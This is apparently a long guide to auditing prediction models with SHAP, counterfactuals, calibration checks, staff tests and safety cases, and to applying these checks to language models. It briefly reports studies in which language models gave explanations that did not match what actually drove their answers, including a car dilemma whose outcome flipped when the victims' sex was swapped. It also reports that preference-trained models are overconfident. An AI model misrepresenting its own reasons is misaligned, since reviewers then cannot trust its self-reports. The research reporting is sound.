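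Omissions from the explanations may also have mattered. In the case where the algorithm did not use the £280,000 income, only the data-centred explanation listed it. The others left it out for that reason, so participants who saw them had to notice the income in the profile.

The experiment included only one example of each error. It also had no group without an explanation, so it cannot show whether any of the four explanations is better than none. The right answer in the last case was debatable. According to the FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025), this applicant had a recent late payment and was using 80% of the available credit, so some participants may have had good reasons to accept the refusal. In the annex, the confidence question asks how people would feel about disagreeing with a decision "if you thought it was wrong", so a confident answer doesn't mean that someone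 expected to notice errors.

### Faults in plain view

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested explanations that directly showed a model's fault. In their randomised trial, published in JAMA in 2023, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants used symptoms, test results and chest X-rays to judge whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They were right 73% of the time without a model.

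They then saw six cases with a model's predictions. In three of them the model was deliberately biased, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024), a summary from a US health agency. One biased model, for example, predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians also saw heat maps of the parts of the X-ray that the model had relied on. The changes in accuracy, in percentage points, come from Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, and from MDedge's *Systemic Bias in AI Models May Undermine Diagnostic Accuracy*:

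| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps recovered only about a fifth of the accuracy that clinicians lost when using the biased models. Most of that loss came from diagnosing conditions that patients did not have. The researchers had expected the heat maps to make the fault obvious because they highlighted irrelevant areas, such as signs of low bone density in patients over 80. But a clinician who sees a bone highlighted still has to work out that the model is using age. The trial was an online survey, so clinicians may behave differently with real patients.

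Seeing how a model works can even make its errors harder to notice. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 people in total estimated apartment prices with help from a simple linear model. Some saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its estimate was much too high for a test apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms.

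People who saw the formula stayed closer to this bad estimate than people who did not. The effect was small, about 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment (1,250 people) and 0.3 in the second (750 people), going by the reported test statistics. For a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people without a model made the best estimates. Seeing a formula with only two features helped people predict the model's estimates but did not help them notice when it was wrong.

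The later experiments suggest that the formula distracted people from the apartment. In the third experiment, people estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who then saw the formula corrected the model's errors better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some people saw a note that the apartment was unusual, and for them the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared.

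### More confidence, but not more accuracy

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,735 case reviews by 37 people, including professional fraud analysts. The reviewers saw the model's score either alone or with one of eight versions of SHAP. No version significantly changed their accuracy.

The odds of a correct decision with SHAP were between 0.76 and 1.19 times the odds without it. An analyst who is right 80% of the time without an explanation would be right 75% to 83% of the time with SHAP. These estimates are imprecise. For interventional SHAP, the 95% confidence interval corresponds to an accuracy of about 68% to 81%, so it could seriously reduce the analyst's accuracy and is unlikely to improve it much.

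Three versions, including conditional SHAP, raised the odds of people reporting greater confidence by about half, but interventional SHAP had no clear effect. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues also found that standard technical measures of explanation quality did not predict which explanations people found clear.

*Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026), a study of counterfactual explanations, reports better results. The researchers asked 236 people to estimate house prices with a model's help. One group saw ordinary counterfactuals, which give a single value for each feature, such as a living area of 95 square metres. Another saw interval counterfactuals, which give a range, such as 90 to 100 square metres. The remaining groups saw SHAP values or no explanation.

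People's estimates were closer to the true house prices with interval counterfactuals than with no explanation, by about 0.16 standard deviations on the transformed scale used in the analysis. The improvements from ordinary counterfactuals (0.12) and SHAP (0.10) were not statistically significant. The three types of explanation did not differ significantly from one another, although Röber and colleagues call interval counterfactuals clearly superior. None of the explanations made people better at predicting the model's output for new houses.

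In the last part of the study, people could estimate a price themselves or leave it to the model. The group that had seen interval counterfactuals chose the model more often than the group without explanations, but not when three of the ten features were hidden. Relying on the model was generally sensible, because people tended to make larger errors on their own. But the study did not vary the model's accuracy, so it does not show whether interval counterfactuals help people reject a bad prediction.

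### Showing a probability instead

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, tested whether people make good use of well-calibrated probabilities. They asked 72 people to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000, and then to choose between their own prediction and the model's. Half were told how often the model was right in similar cases, such as "correct 8 times out of 10". These people chose the model's prediction more often than the others did when its confidence was above 80%, and relied on it less when its confidence was low.

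Seeing the model's probabilities still did not make people's final answers more accurate. People were right 65% of the time on their own and the model 75%, and both struggled with the same cases. A low probability correctly warned people that the model might be wrong, but their own answers in those cases were no better than the model's.

Suppose a model is right about 60 of 100 difficult loan applications and a loan officer is right about 55. If their errors are independent, they disagree on 49 applications, with the model right on 27 and the officer on 22. If the officer knew which of them was right each time they disagreed, she could get 82 of the 100 right. She can't work this out from a probability of 60% on every case, so she does best by always following the model. To do better, she needs information that the model lacks.

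Zhang and colleagues also showed SHAP charts to nine other people. The charts did not help them judge when to trust the model, but a test with so few people could easily miss a real effect.

Recent studies show that the better display depends on the task. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave students ten difficult problems along with an AI's answers, four of which were wrong. Each group had 20 students. The table shows how often they accepted a correct AI answer, and how often they replaced a wrong one with the right answer:

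| Task and display | Accepted correct answers | Corrected wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles, explanation written by AI | 84.2% | 16.2% |
| Visual puzzles, probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% |
| Logic questions, answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Logic questions, explanation written by AI | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| Logic questions, probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% |

For the logic questions, written explanations clearly helped most, raising overall accuracy from 48.5% with the answer alone to 72.5%. Students could check each step against the question. Probabilities helped less, perhaps because the AI often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers. For the visual puzzles, probabilities seemed better, but the differences were not statistically significant. The explanation and probability displays also used different AI models, which may have affected the result.

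Other recent findings are also mixed. In a question-answering task, *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that explanations citing specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12%, while the AI's confidence only weakly predicted whether people switched. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a study of about 200 people, explanations had no effect on people's confidence in their decisions, but people were slightly more confident when the AI was more certain.

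### Why the results differ

These tasks differ partly in whether people can check the answer. A student can work through a logic question, but a loan officer can only look for signs that a score is wrong, and the information she sees may not contain any.

Suppose that the officer is reviewing the applicant with low income, high debt and a missed payment, whose score is 0.50. Three different errors could look the same on her screen:

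| What is wrong | What the officer sees | How she could find out |
|---|---|---|
| The bank recorded the applicant's debt incorrectly | SHAP lists high debt as a reason | Compare the entry with the applicant's documents |
| The applicant is about to start a better-paid job | SHAP lists low income as a reason | Ask the applicant |
| Only 25% of similar applicants default | A score of 0.50 and a plausible SHAP chart | She can't tell from one case; a calibration check is needed |

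SHAP can help the officer catch the incorrect debt by showing her which entry to check. It can also prompt her to ask about income, but only the applicant can tell her about the new job.

People can easily miss even visible errors if they do not know what to look for, as the heat maps showed. A short warning about an unusual case may therefore be more useful than a full explanation of the model.

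### Testing a deployment's own users

Because the results depend so much on the task, a bank or hospital should test its own staff with the displays they will use. It can do this by planting errors among past cases, in a copy of the system that cannot affect real people:

1. Choose errors that could really happen, such as a wrong input, a shortcut, an ignored feature or a badly calibrated score. Include a discriminatory decision, since people who see explanations often miss discrimination.
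2. Mix them with correct outputs. Tell staff that some outputs may be wrong, but not which ones or how many.
3. Randomly assign staff to different displays, such as the score alone, the score with SHAP, and the score with a counterfactual. Have everyone judge some cases without the model as well.
4. Record how often staff accept correct outputs and how often they catch wrong ones. Both figures matter, because someone who rejects everything will catch every error.
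5. Ask staff how confident they are in each decision, and compare this with how often they are right.

Small tests can detect only large differences. The FCA planned for 2,215 people per group to detect a difference of 5 percentage points. A bank with 40 loan officers could assign 20 to each of two displays and give each officer four planted errors, for 80 judgements per display. If each officer tends to answer similarly across the four errors, those 80 judgements may count as only about 50 independent ones. That would usually be enough to detect a difference between catching 30% of errors with one display and 60% with the other, but not between 30% and 40%.

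The bank also has to allow for how common errors are in real use. A test needs plenty of planted errors to measure how many staff catch, but this can make the wrong display look better. Suppose the test gives these results:

| | Score only | Score with SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs accepted | 95% | 90% |
| Wrong outputs caught | 30% | 50% |
| Right decisions if 40% of outputs are wrong | 69% | 74% |
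| Right decisions if 10% of outputs are wrong | 88.5% | 86% |

SHAP attributions lead to more correct decisions only if more than 20% of outputs are wrong. Staff may be more suspicious during a test than in their daily work, so the bank should occasionally plant errors in routine training cases too.

Whether SHAP is useful also depends on how much each kind of mistake costs. If 10% of outputs are wrong, SHAP helps officers catch two more errors per 100 cases but makes them reject 4.5 more correct outputs. If every output recommends a loan and the wrong ones recommend loans that would default, avoiding two bad loans saves the bank 156 (78 each), while refusing 4.5 good ones costs it 99 (22 each). The bank would be better off with SHAP, even though its officers would make fewer correct decisions.

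If staff miss most of the planted errors whichever display they use, the bank could ask them to judge each case before they see the score, or could flag unusual cases for them. It should then repeat the test with new cases, because staff may remember the old ones.

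## Applying the checks to language models

The checks so far assume that a model takes a fixed list of features and always gives the same score for the same values. Organisations now use language models to screen applications, summarise records and advise on decisions, but these models often have no fixed list of features and give different outputs for the same input. SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, so it gives US banks no advice on testing them.

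Suppose the bank gives a language model the applicant's payslip, loan statement and payment history, and asks for her risk of default. The reviewer first has to decide whether a "feature" is a word, a sentence or a whole document. Removing the loan statement, for example, may leave an unrealistic file, since real applications usually include one. The answer may also vary from run to run, so a single changed answer is weak evidence that the removed feature mattered.

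### Attributing an answer to parts of a text

The Shapley formula works for text once the reviewer has chosen how to divide it into pieces. If the pieces are three documents, there are eight combinations. She runs the model on each one, averages the answers and applies the formula as before.

SHAP values depend on what replaces a missing piece of the input text. Suppose the language model gives the same risks as the small loan formula. Replacing the loan statement with one that shows low debt lowers the applicant's risk from 0.50 to 0.20. Deleting the statement lowers it only to 0.35 if the model then gives high and low debt equal weight. The debt seems to matter twice as much when the statement is replaced as when it is deleted.

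Computation is a bigger problem than with tabular data, because a text can have far more pieces. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026), which applies Shapley values to models that read text and images, notes that an exact calculation is impractical for inputs with thousands of pieces. KernelSHAP reduces the work by sampling combinations of pieces, but the reviewer also has to run each combination several times to average out random variation. With 2,000 combinations and ten runs of each, a single explanation takes 20,000 runs.

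Some methods reduce the computation needed. *llmSHAP* (2025) includes a version that reuses stored answers, and proves that its values satisfy the symmetry and dummy axioms. The proof applies to one set of stored answers, though, and another set could give different values. *TokenShapley* (2025) traces an answer to individual tokens (words or parts of words) in the supplied documents. To compute Shapley values quickly, it uses a nearest-neighbour model, so the reviewer still has to check the results against the language model itself.

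A common check is to remove the sentences with the highest attribution values and see whether the answer changes, then keep only those sentences and see whether it stays the same. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) used both tests on generated biographies. Removing the high-value sentences had a limited effect for every attribution method, because models can produce plausible text from memory. A model is unlikely to remember a bank's applicant, but it might still infer her debt from another document after the sentence stating it is removed.

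*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested SHAP on 116 features of a language model's internal activity instead of on words. The researchers altered each feature and measured the effect on the output. SHAP's importance scores had a correlation of only about 0.26 with the size of these effects, and the signs of its values had almost no correlation with the effects' direction (−0.05). This fits the earlier finding that a SHAP value does not reliably show which way a prediction would move.

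### A counterfactual for a prompt

Generated text may not contain a single decision to reverse, and rerunning the same prompt can change the output anyway. Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026), in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, deal with both problems by using a classifier to label each output and explaining how often a label appears. Their algorithm has four steps:

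1. Run the prompt several times and score the outputs. Continue only if the score is above a chosen threshold.
2. Replace one word at a time with underscores, and run and score each new prompt in the same way.
3. Report each word whose removal brings the score below the threshold.
4. Try combinations of the remaining words, smallest first, until there are enough explanations or time runs out.

In one example, two models wrote news stories from the headline "RFK Jr. challenges Trump to debate after 'Democrat plant' accusation". The classifier labelled 8 of Llama's 10 stories right-leaning, above the threshold of 5. Masking "RFK" reduced the count to 3, as did masking "after" and "accusation" together. OLMo, a smaller model, also started at 8. Masking "Trump" reduced its count to 0, but masking "to" reduced it almost as much, to 1. Since "to" has no political meaning, the underscores that replaced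 masked words may have changed the stories.

The method can also produce false explanations when each prompt is run only ten times. If the headline's true rate is 60% and masking has no effect, each masked version still has a 17% chance of scoring below 5 out of 10, so there is an 84% chance that at least one of the headline's ten words will look like an explanation. The reviewer should rerun both the edited and original prompts, perhaps 100 times each, before reporting an edit.

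She should also compare it with an edit that ought not to matter. In an experiment on stories with a negative tone, Goethals and colleagues paraphrased the sentences their explanations had identified, and the average negativity score fell from 0.39 to 0.28. Paraphrasing random sentences reduced it to 0.31, so identifying the right sentences accounted for little of the improvement.

### Changing one attribute in a résumé or record

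A reviewer can test for discrimination by changing only a name, sex or age, but she has to allow for random variation in the model's answers. Suppose an employer's language model recommends an interview for one candidate 60% of the time, whether the name on the résumé is James or Emily. If the reviewer runs each version once, there is a 48% chance that the answers will differ, even though the name has no effect.

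Testing many résumés solves this problem and shows whether an effect extends beyond one candidate. Suppose she runs both versions of 400 résumés, and the answers differ for 90 of them. If the name had no effect, about 45 of the 90 should favour James. If 60 do, chance is an unlikely explanation (p = 0.002).

The same test can show whether a model's explanation is misleading. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it drove straight on and four women if it swerved. The model chose to drive on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve. Each model answered each question only once, so chance may explain part of this, but Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly.

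### Asking the model what would change its answer

Asking a language model for a counterfactual would be much easier than searching for one. A doctor might ask what would have made a patient low-risk, and the model might answer that a blood pressure of 110 instead of 135 would have been enough. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested such answers from seven models on simple predictions about income, house prices and heart disease. They had each model judge every possible case, so they knew the smallest change that would change its prediction.

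| Request to the model | Changes that reversed the answer (income task) | Changes that were the smallest possible (all tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Give a counterfactual | 97% | 3% |
| Give the smallest counterfactual | 36% | 15% |

When the models weren't asked for the smallest change, they usually suggested a much larger one than necessary. To raise a predicted house price above $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 suggested the largest house in the data 46% of the time. This is like telling the loan applicant to fix all three of her problems when lowering her debt would be enough.

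Larger models may be better at explaining their own classifications. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, asked ten models to edit film reviews and pairs of sentences so that their own classifications would change. Each doubling in model size raised the success rate by about 12 percentage points. Asking a model to identify its reasons first produced smaller edits that matched human reasoning better, but these were often less successful at changing the classification, so an explanation that looks more convincing may be less accurate.

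Ordinary written explanations contain some useful information. Mayne, Kang and colleagues asked five models to predict how 18 others would answer slightly altered questions, including some about patients and employees. Seeing the other model's explanation eliminated 11% to 37% of the prediction errors. But 5% to 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. People also predict a model's answers better with its explanations, according to *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), though the benefit depends on how researchers alter the questions.

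Researchers disagree about whether models have special knowledge of themselves. Mayne, Kang and colleagues found that a model's own explanations were more useful than those written by other models, even stronger ones. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues trained models to predict whether changing a prompt would alter their behaviour. The training improved the models' predictions, but a second model trained on the same data learned to predict the first just as well. Three tools for reading a model's internal activity did not improve predictions.

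A reviewer who can run the model can test edits to the prompt without settling this question. Karvonen and colleagues describe a case in which Google's Gemma model gave the wrong range for a piece of code in 26 of 30 responses. After an AI agent renamed two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30. A full investigation, with 5 to 15 such experiments, costs about $1 to $2. The reviewer should run each edit in a new conversation so that the earlier answer cannot influence the result.

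### Three measures of confidence

There are three common ways to get a probability from a language model:

| Measure | How it works | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Read the probability that the model assigns to the words of its answer | Many commercial models do not reveal it |
| Stated confidence | Ask the model how likely its answer is to be right | Depends on the wording of the request |
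| Agreement | Ask the same question many times and count how often the most common answer appears | Requires many runs |

*Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) compares 27 methods for medical consultations, most of them variations on these three.

Token probabilities depend on the preceding text, which is partly why it is hard to say which confidence measure is best. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept each answer fixed and measured its token probability after different prompts. The average was 0.15 after the bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had produced the answer. The AUC of token probability for separating right answers from wrong ones rose from 0.57 to 0.76, while stated confidence had an AUC of 0.70, so either measure could look better depending on the prompt. The ECE of the token probabilities was about 0.31 in both cases, because they were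 mostly too low after the bare question and too high after the original prompt.

In risk prediction, agreement between runs can differ from the probability of the predicted outcome. Suppose an applicant's true risk of default is 0.40. A model that estimated this risk correctly but reported only the more likely outcome would predict repayment on every run. The runs would agree 100% of the time, but only 60% of such applicants would repay. The reviewer should ask for the risk as a number and compare it with outcomes, as she would for any other model. If the bank makes each decision from a single run, she should test single runs, because averaging would hide differences between runs, such as scores of 0.20 and 0.25 for the same applicant.

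### What recent models get right

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 commercial models 200 multiple-choice questions and had them state their confidence. The questions covered topics such as arithmetic and spatial reasoning, not medicine, law or credit. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, at 0.103, close to the 0.105 of one human volunteer. Five models did worse than the 0.1875 that someone would get by guessing among four options and always stating 25%.

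A well-calibrated model could also score worse than 0.1875 if it was often unsure, because the Brier score does not measure calibration alone. But a calibrated model's expected score is at most 0.25, so Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at 0.367, was clearly miscalibrated.

Evidence on risk prediction is less encouraging, though it comes from smaller models. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B gave poorly calibrated risk estimates across 31 datasets, although their scores were still often useful for deciding which cases to pass to a person. In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025), three language models with no training on the task predicted loan repayment with AUCs of 0.61 to 0.67, against 0.73 for a conventional boosted-tree model. A bank with ordinary tabular data may therefore have little reason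 to use a language model for the score itself.

*ProbabilityBench* (2026) provides written credit memos with known default probabilities, such as 12.3%. A tester can compare a model's answer with the known probability without waiting to see whether loans default. A bank would still need outcomes for its own applicants, because their files may differ from the memos.

Training a model to be helpful can damage its calibration. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped those with the same meaning. Models trained only to predict text were well calibrated when they answered directly, but many models trained further to follow instructions were overconfident. In a comparison of three related models, the one trained on people's preferences between answers was much worse calibrated than the one trained only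 to imitate good answers. A likely reason is that training to predict text penalises wrong probabilities, while preference training rewards answers that people like.

Step-by-step reasoning also worsened calibration on mathematics problems, because a model often cannot predict its answer before working through the problem. Further training can partly correct this. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), calibration training reduced one measure's ECE from 0.176 to 0.097 on familiar kinds of question, and from 0.305 to 0.182 on unfamiliar ones.

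### AI agents as auditors

Language models can also check other models. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (Eniolade, July 2026) reports a test of three AI agents on models that predicted breast cancer or death in intensive care. Each agent had to write and run code for four checks, including calibration, and submit a report. Eniolade supplied pseudocode that described each calculation step by step.

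| Agent | Correct calibration result | Fully correct report | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18 of 18 runs | 18 of 18 | $12 |
| GPT-4.1 | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 | $8 |
| GPT-4o | 12 of 18 | 11 of 18 | $27 |

GPT-4o got calibration right whenever it submitted results. In the other six runs it submitted no report or an empty one. It once combined four correct results into a wrong overall score, 34.84 instead of 56.84.

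The calibration check was stricter for well-calibrated models than for poorly calibrated ones. Agents reported a score of 1 − 12 × ECE, with a minimum of zero, and passed if they were within 0.10 of the right score. For a well-calibrated model, they had to get the ECE right to within about 0.008. But one model had an ECE of 0.335, which gave a score of zero, so an agent that calculated its ECE as 0.08 would still have passed.

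The test shows that agents can follow a calibration procedure, but does not show that they can design one. For example, the breast cancer test set had only 114 patients, which is too few for a precise calibration check. The agents did not have to notice this, but a human reviewer should. The reviewer could use an agent to do the calculations, then rerun its code and decide for herself whether the data and the measure were suitable.

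### Which checks carry over

| Check | Status for language models | What the reviewer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing stated risks with outcomes | Transfers | Use the same prompt, model version and number of runs as in practice |
| Changing one attribute | Transfers | Test many files and count changes in each direction |
| Planting errors to test staff | Transfers | Include false statements and omissions in summaries |
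| Shapley values | Needs redesign | State the pieces, what replaces them and the number of runs |
| Counterfactual search | Needs redesign | Confirm each edit with new runs and a control edit |
| Token probability and agreement | Needs redesign | Fix the prompt, and do not treat confidence in an answer as a risk |
| Proving that a text edit is the smallest possible | No accepted version | Claim only that the edit works |
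| Using a model's own explanation as proof of its reasons | No accepted version | Treat it as a hypothesis and test it |
| Calibration of a long summary or piece of advice | No accepted version | Check individual claims against the records |

Summaries are especially difficult to check because one probability cannot describe a text with many claims. Checking each claim separately helps but misses omissions. If a summary of the applicant's file leaves out her missed payment, the loan officer who relies on it could underestimate her risk by half, even if every sentence is true.

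## Combining the results and deciding on release

After a review, the bank or hospital has to decide whether to use the model. The results of the checks may conflict, and a model that passes all three can still be dangerous to act on.

### Which faults each check reveals

| Fault | What shows it | What passes it wrongly | Further test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut present in all available data | SHAP, if someone recognises the feature as suspicious | AUC and calibration on held-out data | Change the feature and rerun; find data without the shortcut |
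| Leaked outcome | SHAP ranking, read alongside the date each value entered the records | AUC and calibration on held-out data | Retrain using only what was known at the time of decision |
| Miscalibration overall | Calibration plot | AUC, SHAP, counterfactuals | Recalibrate, then check again on new cases |
| Miscalibration in one group | Calibration by group | Overall calibration, AUC, SHAP | Collect more outcomes from the group |
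| Unstable decision boundary | Counterfactuals rerun on retrained models | AUC and calibration, which may hardly change | Retrain several times and count changed decisions |
| Biased outcome labels | None of the three reliably; a feature with an odd effect may be a clue | Calibration and AUC, which use the same labels | Investigate how the outcomes arose; measure them another way |
| Wrong input data | SHAP or a counterfactual may point to the entry | Calibration and AUC, if errors are rare | Compare entries with original documents |

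Biased labels are especially hard to detect. Suppose one branch records a default when a payment is 30 days late, while the others wait 90 days. A model could match these records perfectly and still overestimate the risk of that branch's customers.

Leakage can also inflate reported accuracy across a whole field. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) trained ten models on a US health survey of 442,067 people to identify those who had had a heart attack. All ten had an AUC of about 0.89, like many published models. But two of the 39 features were a diagnosis of angina or coronary heart disease and a chest scan, both of which often follow a heart attack. Without them, every model's AUC fell by about 0.05. A test on the next year's survey would probably have missed this leak if that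 survey had asked the same questions.

### The pneumonia model

In the mid-1990s, a US project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains why a project to predict pneumonia risk did not use its neural networks on patients. A simpler model made of readable rules had learned from the same data that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that relied on the prediction might have sent patients with asthma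 home.

Suppose that 5% of these patients die with intensive care and 20% would die at home. A model that predicts a 5% risk of death for them is perfectly calibrated on the hospital's records. If the hospital then sends 100 of them home, about 20 will die instead of 5. A calibration check would reveal the problem only after those deaths. High accuracy on held-out data doesn't rule out the problem either, because, as Caruana (2022) points out, learning the pattern improves the model's score on that test.

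The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern and knew several ways to correct it, but they rejected the networks because they could not tell what else needed correcting. For example, pregnant women might also have received extra care that made them look low-risk. The researchers chose logistic regression, in which anyone could see and change the weight on asthma.

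Caruana and colleagues later trained a more accurate readable model on data from 14,199 of the patients. It adds up one curve for each feature and a few terms for pairs of features. Its AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest. The model showed the asthma pattern, and also that a history of chest pain and chronic lung disease seemed to lower risk, which the original project had missed. The heart rate curve also exposed a quirk in the records, which listed a heart rate of zero for 91% of patients, apparently because staff had entered normal readings that way.

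An expert can repair the model by deleting the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Removing the asthma column before training is less reliable. The 2015 paper lists it as a possible repair for the neural networks, but Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, says it does not solve the problem. A likely reason is that other features, such as wheezing, also identify many asthma patients.

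The repair makes calibration look worse, because if the expert raises the predicted risk for asthma patients to 20% and the hospital keeps treating them intensively, only 5% will die. The expert also has to estimate the 20%, because the records contain few asthma patients who went without intensive care. Caruana adds that an insurer predicting its costs could use the original model unchanged, since the insurer wants to know how many patients will die under the usual care.

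### Harm that good performance can hide

Monitoring a model after release can also give false reassurance. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to all patients with end-stage cancer. To reduce overtreatment, the hospital starts using a model to reserve radiotherapy for patients who are likely to live longest. These patients have slow-growing tumours, but fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy.

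The following invented figures show what could happen to the AUC if the two groups are equally large:

| | Fast-growing tumours: alive after six months | Slow-growing tumours: alive after six months | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone treated | 40% | 60% | 0.60 |
| Only slow-growing tumours treated | 20% | 60% | 0.71 |

The model ranks patients better after release because its use has harmed the patients it predicted would do badly. A calibration check would detect the change, since the model still predicts 40% survival for those patients.

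Good calibration after release does not show that a model helps. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after release, either it has not changed anyone's treatment or the changes made no difference to the outcome. The proof covers a simple case with one yes/no feature and a hospital that previously treated everyone or no one.

One recommended test is a trial that randomly gives some clinicians access to the model and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other clinicians' patients. Developers can also build models that predict a patient's outcome under each treatment, which the pneumonia project needed.

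### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It breaks a main claim into smaller ones, gives evidence for each and explains why the evidence supports the claim. It should also record counter-evidence, which safety engineers call defeaters.

Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, wrote part of a safety case for a neural network that predicts when intensive-care patients can come off a ventilator. They give explanations several roles:

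- During training, developers can find the training cases that most influenced a wrong prediction.
- Before release, doctors can check whether the most important features make medical sense, and counterfactuals can show how much a patient's record must change to reverse a prediction.
- In use, both kinds of explanation can help a doctor decide whether to act on a prediction.

In Jia and colleagues' example, the top five features agreed with medical evidence, while age, sex and ethnicity had little influence. For one patient, each of three counterfactuals changed at least five features, which they treat as evidence of robustness for that patient. However, they used DiCE, which cannot rule out that a smaller change would also change the prediction. They acknowledge that one patient is not enough and mark this part of the argument as unfinished.

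All three counterfactuals also changed the ventilator's mode and recorded a successful breathing test. Doctors control the mode, so even if the list of features looks sensible, a reviewer should ask whether the network partly detects that doctors are already preparing to take the patient off the ventilator.

Jia and colleagues conclude that explanations are useful but cannot assure safety by themselves. Explanations show what a model does, but people still have to judge whether the model is right. Researchers also have no agreed way to compare explanation methods. A model like the one Jia and colleagues describe would often need clinical trials before use.

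A SHAP chart supports a claim only if an argument connects the two. The newsletter article *Every Explanation Is a Simplification* suggests asking what the method leaves out, when the result is reliable, what could change that, and what evidence shows it is reliable now.

### A short argument for the loan model

Suppose the bank's main claim is that it can use the loan model at its current branches for one year without refusing many reliable borrowers or lending to many people who cannot repay. The trial of 1,000 applicants is the one described earlier, and the other evidence is invented for this example.

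| Claim | Evidence | Why it supports the claim | Counter-evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The inputs are correct | Staff compared 300 applications with the original documents and found no errors | A 2% error rate would almost certainly have produced at least one | Rarer errors are still possible |
| The model has no leaks | A list of when each feature enters the records | All three features are known before the decision | Staff may backdate entries |
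| Decisions fall on the right side of the 0.22 threshold | The trial of 1,000 applicants | The bank lent to everyone, so it knows all the outcomes | **Weak link:** for applicants who score 0.15, the true default rate could be anywhere from 16% to 24% |
| Advice to refused applicants works | Staff reran the model with every recommended change | This directly tests the model's decision | A later version may decide differently |

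The weak link affects 350 of the 1,000 applicants. If their true default rate is 24%, the bank will lose an average of 2 on each of their loans.

*Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter et al., 2026) proposes a standard record for such objections. It covers who raised the objection and why, how serious it is, where it applies, what the organisation did about it and what risk remains. The paper also recommends keeping objections that reviewers rejected, since the reasoning may help a later auditor. The bank could record that loan officers will review applicants who score 0.15 until it has about 1,500 outcomes for this group.

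An objection can also concern the model as a whole. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) includes a language model's objection to a safety case for adaptive cruise control. The objection was that the case relied on a black-box component, and engineers might not predict its failures without understanding how it works. The pneumonia researchers had the same concern about their neural networks.

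### The order of work

The order matters because a fault found late can invalidate earlier results:

1. **State the decision that the score will affect.** The pneumonia model suited an insurer but not a hospital admissions desk.
2. **Check the labels, inputs and feature dates.** A leak or biased label makes every later measure of performance misleading.
3. **Train a readable model for comparison.** If it performs as well, the bank can switch before spending money on explaining the complex one.
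4. **Use SHAP and altered inputs to look for shortcuts.** Removing a shortcut means retraining, so this should come before the final calibration.
5. **Check ranking and calibration where people will use the model, overall and by group.** Repair the probabilities if necessary, and test the repair on new cases.
6. **Fix the model version and prepare the explanations.** Recalibration can change both SHAP values and advice.
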